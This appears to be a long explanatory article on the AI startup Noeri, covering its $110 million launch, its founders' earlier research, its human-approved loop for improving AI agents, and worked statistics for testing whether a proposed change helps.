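# Noeri: the Stanford founders' self-improving AI company, its methods and its $110 million launch

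## What is Noeri, and what did it announce?

Noeri is an American artificial intelligence company that builds what it calls self-improving AI, systems that get better with use at a business's or research group's own tasks. Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, both professors of computer science at Stanford University, founded it in May 2026, as Kim reported in *Noeri AI* (2026), and run it as co-chief executives. The company works from Palo Alto, California, and Zurich. It launched publicly on 16 November 2026 and announced that it had raised $110 million from investors led by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures.

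The founders pronounce the name noh-EH-ree. According to the company's home page, *The plural of intelligence*, it is the plural of *noerus*, which the founders translate as "intelligent, gifted with understanding". Kim gives the word as Latin. The plural is deliberate because Choi and Guestrin want a world of many AIs, built and owned by the people who know a given problem best, rather than one superintelligence controlled by a few.

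### The round

Four other venture firms joined Menlo: Madrona Venture Group, Kindred Ventures, Wing Venture Capital and NEA (New Enterprise Associates). *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* (Dina, 2026) lists three more backers as strategic investors: Cisco Investments, NVIDIA and Snowflake. A strategic investor is an operating company that invests partly for its own business reasons. NVIDIA sells the chips that much of the world's AI runs on, Cisco sells networking equipment, and Snowflake sells a service for storing and analysing company data, so all three could gain if more businesses ran their own AI.

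The published lists of investors differ slightly. *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems* (Wheatley, 2026) omits NVIDIA, apparently by mistake, since the other reports name it and Noeri's home page shows its logo among the investors'. Choi's post about the launch adds a ninth investor, AIx Ventures, but the firm appears neither among those logos nor in the press lists, so its part in the round remains unconfirmed.

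Noeri did not disclose its valuation, the price that the investors put on the whole company, so outsiders cannot work out how much of it the $110 million bought. For example, the investors would together hold 22% at a valuation of $500 million, including the new money, or 11% at $1 billion. The launch coverage also gives the round no label such as "seed" or "Series A", reports no revenue and names no paying customer. That is not unusual for a company six months old, but it means that the size of the round reflects investors' confidence, not sales.

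Chaturvedi (2026) reports in *Noeri Raises $110 Million in Funding Led by Menlo Ventures* that the money will fund research and development and a larger technical team, and that Noeri is hiring in both cities. The company's home page already shows a founding team of seventeen people besides the two chief executives.

Most of these facts come from the company. Bloomberg broke the story on the morning of the launch with an interview of Choi, and Noeri put out a press release the same day, *Noeri, Founded by Leading Stanford AI Professors, Launches with $110 Million* (2026). Dina and Wheatley both drew on those two texts. Their agreement is good evidence of what Noeri announced, but no evidence that the product works. Noeri has published no independent performance results.

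### Two lines of business

Guestrin said in the launch announcement that every company Noeri talks to must choose between paying more for the best model and accepting worse results from a cheaper one. As an alternative, Noeri offers software that examines a customer's data and workflows, then suggests changes to the instructions, the tools, the choice of model for each step and, where worthwhile, the models themselves. A person approves each change before it takes effect. The company told reporters that customers keep ownership of their data and any workflows and models they build.

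Noeri also promises to measure quality and cost on the customer's own traffic, using the customer's own metrics, rather than on a public benchmark (a standard test that anyone can run on any model). This makes sense for buyers, since a high benchmark score may mean little for their own work. But outsiders won't see the results unless someone publishes them.

The second line is scientific discovery. Dina says Noeri wants AI to work alongside scientists, forming hypotheses, running experiments and using the results to choose what to try next, on problems that range from new molecules and proteins to complex technical systems. Such a search can take a very large number of attempts, and the company argues that smaller, specialised models make it affordable. This side of the business seems less far along. The home page's product section covers agents that companies already run or want to build,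 while discovery appears under research, as the question of how AI finds answers that no one has found.

### The vocabulary, in one example

You need about ten technical terms to judge any of this. Suppose a plumbing parts wholesaler gets three hundred emails a day from builders who want to return something, and it wants AI to handle them.

The **model** here is a large language model, a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word-fragment that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Everything particular about a model's behaviour comes from its **weights**, the numbers, often many billions of them, that the program multiplies and adds to compute the probabilities from the text.

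Nobody sets the weights by hand. They start out more or less random, and training adjusts them. Say the training text contains the sentence "we will send you a refund", and the model, given the first five words, assigns "refund" a probability of 0.20. Engineers measure the error as the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here 1.61. At a probability of 0.25 the error would be 1.39, so training should push the probability up. For each weight, calculus gives a slope, meaning how fast the error would grow if that weight went up a little, and the training program then moves the weight a small step the other way:

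new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

Repeated over trillions of words, this one rule produces a model that can write a passable email about a valve.

The model cannot yet write the wholesaler's email, because it has not been given the wholesaler's returns policy. The simplest remedy is the **prompt**, the text the model receives when it is used. The wholesaler writes that it takes back unopened parts within thirty days, adds the builder's message, and sends both to the model. If the policy changes to sixty days, somebody edits one line of the prompt, and the model's weights stay the same.

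A model's reply is only text, but handling a return involves looking up an order, checking a date and issuing a refund. An **agent** is a model that carries out such a task over many steps by using tools. The model produces a request to look up order 4471, and ordinary software runs the lookup and adds the result to the prompt. The model then produces the next request, and so on until the refund has gone out or the case has gone to a member of staff. Different steps can go to different models. A small, cheap model might sort the three hundred emails by type, while the few angry or complicated ones go to a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models available at the time. **Orchestration** means deciding which model or tool handles each step, and in what order.

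The wholesaler also has to decide where its models come from. A **closed model**, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, is available only through its maker's service. The wholesaler sends text to the maker's computers, pays by the amount of text and never sees the weights. Anyone can download an **open-weight model** and run it on their own or rented machines, though the maker may keep the training data secret. Noeri works with both kinds. Around a closed model, it can rewrite prompts, add tools and change the orchestration, but it can alter the weights only through whatever retraining service the maker sells, and the result stays on the maker's computers. Open-weight models are therefore the natural starting point for the models that Noeri promises customers can train and keep.

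There are several ways to alter weights for a particular job, and the differences between them recur in research by Noeri's staff. **Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model on a narrower body of data or tasks. In its simplest form, the wholesaler collects five thousand old emails with its best clerks' replies and applies the rule above to those replies. The model becomes more likely to write what the clerks would have written. However, this method needs good examples and does little to make the model better than the clerks.

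**Reinforcement learning** trains the model with a score instead of an example. The model handles the same email eight times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. A checking program gives each attempt 1 if the refund matches the policy and the order record, and 0 if it does not. If three attempts succeed, the average score is 0.375, so each success is 0.625 above average and each failure is 0.375 below. A common method changes the weights in proportion to those gaps, which makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. No one has to write an example answer, but someone has to write a check that rewards the right thing, which is the hard part for many office tasks.

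With **distillation**, the examples come from another model, usually a stronger one. The wholesaler could have an expensive frontier model answer fifty thousand returns emails, then train a small open-weight model on the answers. If the stronger model's probabilities are available, they carry more information than its final answer. For example, "refund 0.7, exchange 0.2, refuse 0.1" shows that an exchange was a reasonable second choice, which is lost if the small model sees only "refund". If it works, the small model handles returns nearly as well as the big one at a fraction of the running cost, though it may be useless for anything else.

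### Why most models stay as they are

Dina reports Noeri's claim that most AI models stop learning once their training ends. This is true of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The computer uses them to produce a reply but doesn't change them. A model that processes email therefore uses the same weights for the three-hundredth message of the day as for the first, even if a clerk has corrected the same mistake forty times. Changing the weights takes a separate calculation, which somebody has to decide to run.

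It also takes far more memory than running the model. Each weight is usually stored in two bytes, so a model with eight billion weights fills 16 gigabytes of memory when it is answering emails. A standard training run also stores each weight's slope, a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that steady the steps. The total is about 16 bytes per weight, or 128 gigabytes, before the intermediate results of the calculation. Some methods need less memory because they train only a small add-on to the model, but they still need something to learn from. An ordinary working day supplies little of it, because most builders who get a wrong answer telephone instead of marking it as wrong.

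The makers of large models have other reasons to keep the weights fixed. One set of weights usually serves many customers, so a lesson drawn from the wholesaler's emails would change the answers that a hospital or a law firm gets, and might reveal some of the wholesaler's private information. Training on something new can also damage what a model could do before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. After a month of learning only from returns, for example, the model may be worse at quotations. Makers also test a particular version before release, so changing the weights afterward would leave customers using a version that hasn't been tested.

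Some of these reasons weaken when a model belongs to one company and does one job. The wholesaler has no other customers' answers to protect, and it can tolerate a returns model that loses skills unrelated to returns. This is a large part of the case for Noeri's approach, though forgetting, testing and the shortage of feedback remain problems.

The claim is less accurate about products than about weights. A chatbot that remembers a user's name from last week has usually stored a note and put it back into the prompt, with no change to the model. The wholesaler could get much of the benefit the same way if someone kept a growing file of corrected mistakes and included the relevant ones with each new email. Much of what Noeri offers, including better instructions, better tools and a better choice of model, also works without changing any weights. Noeri therefore uses "self-improving" for anything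 from a reworded paragraph to a newly trained model, and a customer could buy a system that fits the description but never has its weights updated.

In discussions of AI's future, recursive self-improvement also means AI that does the research to produce better AI, which then does that research better. Noeri comes close to this idea when it lists automating the craft of building AI among its research aims. But its product has a narrower purpose, which is to make the wholesaler's returns desk work better next month than it does now. The next general-purpose model would still come from elsewhere.

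## Who founded Noeri, and what had they done before?

Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin were colleagues at the University of Washington before either became a professor at Stanford. Choi's best-known work at Washington was about common sense, and Guestrin's was about general tools for machine learning, so Wheatley somewhat overstates their focus in SiliconANGLE by saying they spent years there developing self-improving systems. Still, both produced methods that a company like Noeri could use, and for now those methods are much of what outsiders can judge the company by. Most of the work is well over a year old and used models that are now obsolete, so its scores are out of date.

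### Yejin Choi and common sense

Choi studied computer engineering at Seoul National University and earned her doctorate at Cornell, according to Kim. She taught at Stony Brook University in New York State, then moved to Washington, where she also ran research at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit lab in Seattle. She then worked at NVIDIA. In January 2025, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI announced her appointment to a chair and said she would work on common sense and on the shift from large language models to small ones (Stanford HAI, 2025). She had won a MacArthur fellowship, an unrestricted award known as the "genius grant", in 2022, according to Stanford University's *Yejin Choi*.

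In an interview with Stanford HAI, Choi recalled that when she began working on common sense, people looked down on the subject because the field had made so little progress. She thought it mattered because understanding depends on so much that nobody writes down. A story may mention that Anna paid Ben a compliment, but it will probably leave out that Ben was pleased, since any reader knows that already. A program that learns only from text has less evidence of such facts than a person does.

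In *ATOMIC* (2018), Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, with Choi as senior author, tried to fill the gap by asking people. They gathered about 24,000 short descriptions of everyday events, such as "X makes Y's coffee", from stories, books and other collections. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to answer nine kinds of question about the events, including what X wanted, what X had to do first and how Y would feel. For the coffee example, workers wrote that X wanted to be helpful and needed to put coffee in the filter, and that Y would feel grateful. This gave the team 877,000 if-then statements. Other workers checked a sample and judged 86.2% of it valid.

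A list like this covers only the events on it. In *COMET*, Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) therefore fine-tuned GPT, OpenAI's 2018 language model, on ATOMIC to write new entries. When the model gave one answer per question about events outside the training data, human judges accepted 77.5% of its answers, close to the 86.2% they accepted from people. With ten answers per question, the figure fell to 56.5%. A model of the same design that started from random weights scored 49.5% on the ten-answer test, so some of what GPT had learned from ordinary text helped with the new task.

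Bosselut and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, which matters to any firm that hopes to train a model on its own records. On a measure of word overlap with human answers, the model scored 14.3 with the full 710,000 statements, 12.7 with a tenth of them and 5.1 with a hundredth. A hundredth is about 7,100 statements, more than the plumbing wholesaler's five thousand answered emails. The experiment shows that performance can fall sharply when there is little training data, although today's models start out much more capable and need fewer examples.

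### A student model that beat its teacher

People still had to write COMET's training data. *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) used GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model, to write the data instead. Choi was again the senior author, and Ximing Lu, now on Noeri's founding team, was a co-author. Of Choi's older work, this paper is the closest to what Noeri sells.

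The team gave GPT-3 ten sample events in a prompt and had it write more, until they had 165,000. They then asked GPT-3 seven kinds of question about each event and collected ten answers to each. After they removed duplicates and fragments, 6.5 million statements remained. Producing them cost an estimated $6,000. West and colleagues estimated that the comparable human-written collection, a tenth of the size, cost about $40,000.

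The cheap statements were worse. Raters accepted 78.5% of them, against 86.8% of the human-written ones. So the team paid people to mark 10,000 of GPT-3's statements as right or wrong and trained a small program, the critic, to predict those verdicts. The improved teacher then looks like this:

P(x) ∝ P_GPT-3(x | prompt) × A(x)

Here x is a statement, and A(x) is 1 if the critic accepts it and 0 if not. The formula only removes the statements the critic rejects and keeps the rest in the proportions in which GPT-3 wrote them. Dropping the worst fifth of the statements raised the acceptance rate to 88.4%, and keeping only the best 38% raised it to 96.4%.

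Finally the team fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model, on the statements. This step needs only the teacher's text, not its probabilities, which OpenAI did not supply in full for GPT-3, so the method also works with a closed model. Human raters then judged the answers of several models on 1,000 questions about new events:

| Model | Commonsense training data | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
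| GPT-2 XL | None | 45.1% |
| GPT-3 (the teacher) | None, but examples in the prompt | 73.3% |
| Student | All of GPT-3's statements | 78.4% |
| COMET, rebuilt on GPT-2 XL | Human-written statements | 81.5% |
| Student | Statements that passed a looser filter | 82.9% |
| Student | Statements that passed the strictest filter | 87.5% |

The student outperformed its teacher even without the critic. West and colleagues suggest that training smoothed out some of GPT-3's mistakes and that having only one subject to learn helped, but they left the question open. The further rise to 87.5% is easier to explain, because the critic added 10,000 human judgments that GPT-3 did not have. A business that wants the same effect needs its own source of judgments.

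The team's description of the student as a hundred times smaller than GPT-3 makes the result look slightly better than it was. The team used the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, only to write the events. It used a smaller version, Curie, for the answers because twelve million requests to the largest one would have cost too much, and the comparison in the table appears to use Curie as well. The raters also judged only whether an answer was plausible, which is an easier standard than whether a refund matches the policy.

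### Delphi and its critics

Choi's most disputed project, Delphi, used much the same method, a fine-tuned model and many human opinions, on questions of right and wrong. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 11 billion weights on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. A user typed in a situation and got a verdict. Delphi labeled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

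Delphi gave the expected verdict on 92.8% of the situations it had not seen from the same collection. Jiang and colleagues compared this with 60.2% for GPT-3 when it was given no examples to follow. With thirty examples in the prompt, GPT-3 reached 82.8%. Delphi also did better on 259 situations that the team wrote by hand to test changes of context, scoring 88.7% against 75.4% at best for GPT-3.

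Ai2 put Delphi online in October 2021. According to an article from the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, visitors soon got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements. It also gave odd answers about money, rating spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as okay but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and soon afterwards visitors had to tick three boxes of terms and conditions before asking anything.

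The fullest criticism, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021), covered more than Delphi's bad answers. It objected first to the data, because much of it came from Reddit and the people who labelled the underlying datasets were mostly white and North American. Some of Delphi's verdicts also weren't moral judgments. For example, it called it bad to drink soy milk with a soy allergy, which is medical advice.

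Talat and colleagues also rejected the claim that Delphi only described what people think. They argued that the answer "it's wrong" is an instruction to the user, whatever the program's makers intended. And if the training data contains real moral disagreement, any single verdict overrides some of the views in it. They see ethics as something people work out by arguing, often against the majority of their day, so an average of current opinion can't replace it. They also objected that no one can hold a program responsible when its verdict does harm.

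Choi, Jiang and their co-authors answered in a revised version of the Delphi paper. They argued that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, for example when they screen job applications, and that regulation and human supervision can't keep up with all of them. They added that leaving such systems ignorant of human norms is also a choice. They conceded that Delphi was biased and inconsistent. Their approach drew on the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed building an account of ethics from many people's considered judgments. Rawls later added top-down constraints, such as requirements of justice, which can overrule a popular belief. The team presented Delphi as a first attempt at the bottom-up part. They published a journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

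The reply makes a good case that machines need some grasp of norms. It is less convincing on whether those norms should come from a majority vote among online workers, and its appeal to Rawls doesn't help much while the top-down half is missing. Choi's later work on pluralistic alignment, which tries to make models reflect differing values instead of a single average, partly addresses the critics' objections. Noeri faces an easier problem because its customer decides what counts as a good result. But a returns desk that scores its AI on how few refunds it pays is also making a moral choice, and the builders who send the emails have no say in it.

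### Carlos Guestrin and choosing what to measure

Guestrin has spent more of his career in companies, and Noeri says it is his seventh startup. He earned his doctorate at Stanford, taught at Carnegie Mellon University from 2004 and moved to the University of Washington in 2012.

At Carnegie Mellon he supervised Andreas Krause, who is now on Noeri's founding team. They studied where to put sensors when you can afford only a few. Suppose you can buy five thermometers for a building with a hundred possible places to put them. There are about 75 million ways to choose the five places, too many to compare properly. A shortcut is to pick the most informative place, then the place that adds the most information to the first, and so on. This takes only 490 comparisons, but it could in principle lead to a poor set.

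Krause and Guestrin showed that the shortcut can't fall far short of the best possible choice here, because information has diminishing returns. A second thermometer in a corridor adds less than the first. Mathematicians call a measure with this property submodular. When you choose *k* sensors, each step closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap to the best possible set, so after *k* steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of the best score. For five sensors that is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so the shortcut achieves at least 67% of the best score. The guarantee never drops below about 63%, however many sensors there are, though it needs a small correction for the measure of information they preferred. With Jure Leskovec and others, they used the same reasoning to place contamination detectors in water pipes and to choose which blogs to read to catch news early.

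A company that improves AI from daily work has a similar problem. The wholesaler's clerks may have time to check only twenty of the day's three hundred replies. Which ones they check matters a good deal, because the system would learn little from twenty nearly identical replies about unopened valves.

### GraphLab, Turi and Apple

Guestrin's group at Carnegie Mellon also built GraphLab, free software for running machine learning across many processors when the data forms a network. In a film recommendation system, for instance, the estimate of a viewer's taste depends on the films they rated, and the estimate for each film depends on its viewers. GraphLab tracked which estimates needed updating when another changed, so programmers didn't have to.

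Guestrin turned GraphLab into a company in Seattle in 2013. The company later changed its name to Dato and then Turi, and its product grew into a general kit for building features such as recommendations and fraud detection. Apple bought it in 2016, for about $200 million according to press reports, and Guestrin went on to lead machine learning and AI there. Madrona and NEA, two of the venture firms that backed GraphLab, have also invested in Noeri. They have seen him build and sell a company, which may explain some of their confidence, though Turi sold tools to programmers and did not promise self-improving systems.

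Guestrin then returned to Stanford, where he directs the Stanford AI Lab. At a Madrona summit in September 2026, two months before Noeri's launch, he argued that one or two companies that own models cannot be allowed to control the future of intelligence, SiliconANGLE reported.

### XGBoost

Guestrin's most widely used work is XGBoost, a program that he and Tianqi Chen, then his doctoral student at the University of Washington, described in 2016. It makes predictions from tables of data, such as the chance that a borrower defaults, using decision trees, which are short chains of questions that end in a number. A single small tree predicts badly, so XGBoost adds together the results of many, training each new one to predict the errors that the earlier ones left.

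Suppose the wholesaler wants to predict how many days a returned part takes to arrive. It has four past parcels: a light one from nearby (2 days), a heavy one from nearby (4), a light one from far away (7) and a heavy one from far away (11). The average is 6, so the program starts by predicting 6 days for every parcel. The first tree splits the parcels only by distance, and the second only by weight.

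| Prediction | Near, light (2) | Near, heavy (4) | Far, light (7) | Far, heavy (11) | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with the average | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 46 |
| Add tree 1: near −3, far +3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Add tree 2: light −1.5, heavy +1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 10.5 | 1 |

The starting guess was 4 days too high for one nearby parcel and 2 too high for the other, so the first tree corrects both by the average, −3. The idea, called boosting, was already old when Chen and Guestrin took it up. Their version makes each correction smaller, because a tree that fits four parcels perfectly may have fitted a coincidence. With the usual setting, it divides the nearby parcels' total error by the number of those parcels plus one, so the first correction would be −6 ÷ 3 = −2 instead of −3. They also made the program fast on very large tables with missing entries, which contributed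 as much to its popularity as the mathematics did.

XGBoost is a good credential for building tools that other people rely on, but it is weaker evidence that Noeri can build AI that improves itself. An XGBoost model doesn't change after training unless someone retrains it. It also works on columns of numbers, whereas most of Noeri's customers will bring emails, documents and conversations.

### LIME

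In the same year, Guestrin, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and Sameer Singh published LIME, a method for explaining a single decision by a model too complicated to follow. If a model labels a builder's email "urgent", for example, LIME makes hundreds of copies with different words missing and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving each word a fixed number of points and giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. If the urgency score drops whenever "flooding" is missing, that word gets many points. The user sees a short list of the words that mattered.

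In one experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolf photographs in its training data had snow in the background, so it learned to detect snow. Ten of 27 students who had taken a machine learning course trusted the model after seeing its decisions. Only three did after LIME highlighted the parts of each picture that drove the decision.

Dina reports that each change Noeri's system proposes comes with an explanation for the person who approves it. LIME shows that a good explanation can help people catch a model that is right for the wrong reasons. But LIME's formula holds only near the one email or photograph it started from, and it can change when the randomly altered copies change. A language model's written account of why a prompt should change has no such formula behind it, so a reviewer would do better to rely on test results.

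### The founding team

Noeri's launch team includes many researchers, and many of them had worked with one of the two founders. Krause is a professor at ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university. Jonas Hübotter and Thomas Kleine Buening worked with him there on training models while they solve a problem and on letting a model learn from its own corrected answers. Noeri hasn't said why it opened an office in Zurich, but the likely reason is that these three people from the same university group were there.

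Several others worked with Choi at Washington. Ximing Lu contributed to symbolic knowledge distillation and to ToolOrchestra, which trains a small model to direct larger ones. Jaehun Jung has studied distillation and ways to make training data with models. Jiacheng Liu built software that traces a model's output to matching passages in its training data, which could help a customer find the source of a wrong answer.

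Pan Lu, from Stanford, worked on AgentFlow, a method for training agents. Lu also worked with Guestrin on TextGrad, which improves prompts using written criticism. Danqi Chen became known at Princeton for systems that find relevant documents and answer questions from them. Yuda Song studied reinforcement learning at Carnegie Mellon, including the conditions under which a model can improve by judging its own answers.

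Prithviraj Ammanabrolu is a professor at the University of California, San Diego, and has trained language agents with reinforcement learning for over a decade, according to Noeri. Jiang and colleagues note that he and others used Delphi's verdicts to steer agents in text-based games towards socially acceptable behaviour.

These specialties closely match the company's promises: distillation for cheap models, reinforcement learning for agents, and continual learning for improving models after deployment. The papers are weaker evidence that the same people can keep software running inside a wholesaler or a bank, where much of the work involves old databases and access rights. Guestrin has the most obvious experience of that work, from Turi and Apple.

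### Two jobs at once

Noeri's biographies describe both chief executives as current Stanford professors and mention no leave of absence. Choi has held two posts at once before. An older biography, Stanford HAI's *Yejin Choi*, lists her as both a professor at the University of Washington and a senior research manager at Ai2. She was later a distinguished scientist at NVIDIA while she held her Stanford chair, according to the Vector Institute's *Professor Yejin Choi*. NVIDIA has since invested in Noeri.

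Stanford lets full-time professors do outside consulting for up to thirteen days a quarter, about one day a week. It expects professors on active duty not to hold significant management jobs elsewhere, and those who want one normally take leave. Choi and Guestrin share the job of chief executive at a company with $110 million to spend, which plainly falls under that rule. They may have taken leave, or agreed some other arrangement with the university, without announcing it.

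Choi's Stanford University profile, in a copy from May 2026, the month she co-founded Noeri, lists doctoral students she supervises and several others whose dissertations she helps examine. A student whose supervisor runs a company in the same field may feel pressure to choose topics that suit the company, or may hesitate to publish a result that would hurt it. Universities usually deal with this by appointing a second supervisor and requiring professors to disclose their financial interests.

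Stanford might also have a claim to some of Noeri's technology. Dina reports that Choi has said the idea for the company came partly from helping a Stanford microbiology and immunology team use OpenAI's models more cheaply. Stanford generally owns inventions that its staff make in their university work or with substantial use of its resources. If Noeri's product builds on anything patentable from that project, the company would need a licence from the university before it could promise customers ownership of the result.

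## How does Noeri's improvement loop work?

On its home page, Noeri divides the loop into four stages: the agent works in production, learns from outcomes, upgrades its tools and models, and finds further gains and opportunities. The list doesn't include the human approval described in the launch coverage. So far, the company has explained what the loop can change in more detail than how changes are chosen.

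### From a day's work to a proposed change

Suppose the plumbing wholesaler also has an agent that checks suppliers' invoices. The agent and all figures about it below are invented. It compares each invoice with the order and the delivery note, then either approves the invoice for payment or refers it to a clerk.

For the wholesaler, the data and workflows that the software studies would be the invoices and orders, the agent's record of each check, and what the clerks did next. Noeri promises that every task, failure and correction becomes a lesson, but some are much more informative than others. A clerk who overrules the agent and notes the reason gives the software almost everything it needs. A supplier's complaint shows that something went wrong, but may not show which line the agent misread. If the agent passes an invoice it should have rejected, the mistake looks like a correct decision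 until somebody notices that money is missing.

If the software finds that the agent keeps referring invoices with a separate delivery charge because their totals don't match the orders, it could propose a new sentence in the prompt telling the agent to subtract delivery before comparing totals. It could also write a small tool to do the subtraction, so the model doesn't have to. It could send these invoices to a stronger model and the rest to the cheap one. Or it could fine-tune an open-weight model on old invoices and the clerks' corrections. The new sentence costs almost nothing and is easy to remove. Fine-tuning costs far more and risks catastrophic forgetting, which is presumably why Noeri reserves it for cases where the benefit justifies the expense.

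*A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026), which Noeri published a week after the launch, describes the loop in more technical terms. The loop starts with an open-weight model and improves the data, the harness and the models. The harness is the software around a model, including its instructions, tools and orchestration. Data is a new item on the list and probably means the examples that the models learn from. The published tests all used open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, so they don't show how well the loop improves agents that run on closed models.

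### Approval, and what remains in outline

Dina compares approving each change, which comes with an explanation, to a code review. In a code review, a programmer submits changes to a program with a note explaining them, and they are added only if a colleague approves them after reading them and checking the results of automatic tests. The comparison fits changes to prompts better than changes to weights. A reviewer can read a new sentence in a prompt in seconds, though its effect on thousands of invoices is hard to foresee. For a change to eight billion weights, which nobody can read, the reviewer has to rely on the explanation and the test results.

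Wen's (2026) survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, describes such systems by what they update, what feedback they use, what each version inherits from the last and what outside control they are under. Noeri has been fairly clear about the updates and the control, but less so about the feedback and inheritance. Its home page mentions outcomes, for instance, but doesn't explain how the software detects a bad one when nobody complains, or whether a customer can go back to an earlier version. It also doesn't explain how the software chooses between a new sentence and a newly trained model, or how many proposals a reviewer should expect each week.

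Wen also warns that updates can interact. The sentence about delivery charges might correct a recurring error in one model but cause new ones in its replacement. Two changes that each passed a test could do harm together, so someone has to retest the whole agent as changes accumulate.

None of this requires the loop itself to get better at proposing changes. Wen treats that as a separate achievement, which studies have shown only in limited settings.

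### Is the new version better?

The wholesaler has set aside 200 invoices with known correct answers. The current agent gets 176 of them right, or 88%. With the new sentence about delivery charges, it gets 182 right, or 91%. The reviewer then has to decide whether to approve the change.

The answer depends on how much the scores would move by luck. Another 200 invoices would have included a few more hard ones or a few less, and the scores would have come out differently. The standard error measures the typical size of that movement. For a share *p* of right answers among *n* cases, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. To get the standard error of a gain, add the two versions' squared errors and take the root. This treats the two sets of results as independent, as if each version had checked its own 200 invoices:

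standard error of the gain = √(0.88 × 0.12 / 200 + 0.91 × 0.09 / 200) ≈ 0.031

The 3-point gain is thus about one standard error, so the reviewer can't yet distinguish it from chance. A change that did nothing would appear to get six or more extra invoices right a little under one time in five. A rough 95% range for the true effect runs from 3 points worse to 9 points better. If the wholesaler gets 5,000 invoices a month, the change could cause up to 150 more mistakes a month or prevent up to 450.

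A common rule of thumb is to wait for a gain of two standard errors. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many:

*n* = 2² × (0.88 × 0.12 + 0.91 × 0.09) / 0.03² ≈ 830 cases per version

Even that is a minimum. If the true gain is exactly 3 points, the measured gain will fall short of two standard errors about half the time, because chance is as likely to lower it as to raise it. An 80% chance of measuring a gain of at least two standard errors would take about 1,700 cases per version.

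The same arithmetic applies to the company's own results. On PRBench, a set of finance and law tasks from the data company Scale AI, the unimproved DeepSeek model scored 48.7% at best, at a cost of 1.8 cents per task. A version that Noeri had put through its loop scored 57.4% for 2.1 cents. Each score has a standard error of 1.1 points, so the gain is more than five standard errors, too large to be plausibly explained by chance. On AutomationBench, which tests office workflows, two Noeri versions built on a DeepSeek model scored 57.5% and 56.8%, with standard errors of 3.6 points. That difference is too small to show which is better, but the first costs 9.5 cents per task and the second 4.7, so the second is the more sensible choice.

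Noeri ran these versions three times over the same tasks. This is good practice because an agent can treat the same invoice differently from one run to the next, and repeating the test averages out some of that randomness. However, it doesn't add new cases, so three runs over 200 invoices still cover only 200 invoices.

### Running both versions on the same cases

The reviewer can do much better by running both versions on the same 200 invoices and comparing them one by one. Suppose the results are these:

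| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 174 | 2 |
| Old version wrong | 8 | 16 |

The totals are still 176 and 182, but the two versions got the same result on 190 invoices, so those invoices don't help determine which version is better. Any unusually hard invoices among them were hard for both versions. This removes most of the luck from the comparison and leaves the ten invoices on which the versions differ.

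If the change made no real difference, each of those ten would be as likely to favour the old version as the new, like a coin toss. Ten tosses produce eight or more heads 5.5% of the time. The same 200 invoices now show a difference of nearly two standard errors. At this rate of disagreement, reaching two standard errors would take about 220 shared cases, compared with 830 separate ones for each version.

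The saving depends on how often the versions disagree. With 15 invoices fixed and 9 broken, the net gain would still be six, but chance alone would produce a gain at least that large about 15% of the time. Adding a sentence usually leaves most answers unchanged, but a newly trained model may fix many and break many others. The reviewer then needs more cases to detect the same average gain.

Fewer cases mean less work for the clerks. If a clerk needs five minutes to work out the right answer for an invoice, 220 invoices would take about 18 hours, while two separate sets of 830 would take about 138 hours.

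The wholesaler can continue the comparison after the test. Noeri promises to track quality and cost on the customer's own traffic, but a before-and-after comparison can mislead, since a new supplier or the end of the financial year also changes the error rate. Here, both versions could check every incoming invoice for a few weeks while only the old version's decisions took effect, and the clerks would review only the disagreements. Running both versions is harder for an agent that negotiates with a customer, because the customer can reply to only one of them. Companies usually split such traffic at random instead, which again requires a large number of cases.

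### What the customer has to supply

Noeri advertises that its AI needs little labelled data, meaning examples with the right answer attached. That may be true for learning, but the arithmetic above is about testing, which needs right answers however the software arrived at its proposal. Wen's survey lists the quality of feedback and independent validation among the field's main constraints, and at a company like the wholesaler both have to come largely from the customer.

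The first requirement is a log of what happened to each invoice after the agent processed it. Most companies have only part of this log. Clerks see the invoices the agent refers to them, so they catch needless referrals, but nobody routinely checks the ones it passes. If the agent passes 4,500 of 5,000 invoices a month and every test case comes from the other 500, the test can't detect wrongly passed invoices, which are the expensive mistakes. Someone has to check a random sample of the passed invoices too.

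Then the company must decide what counts as better. In the table, the new version corrected eight needless referrals. Say the two invoices it got newly wrong had inflated delivery charges, and the agent, now told to subtract delivery, passed them for payment. If a needless referral costs $3 of a clerk's time and a wrongly passed invoice costs $400 on average, the results look quite different:

| | Needless referrals | Wrongly passed | Cost of the errors |
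|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 22 | 2 | $866 |
| New version | 14 | 4 | $1,642 |

The version with more right answers does nearly twice the damage. Two invoices are too few to confirm this, but a reviewer should still reject the change or ask for a limit on the delivery charges the agent can ignore. Noeri's software can calculate any metric the customer chooses, but somebody has to specify that one kind of mistake matters more to the wholesaler than a hundred of another.

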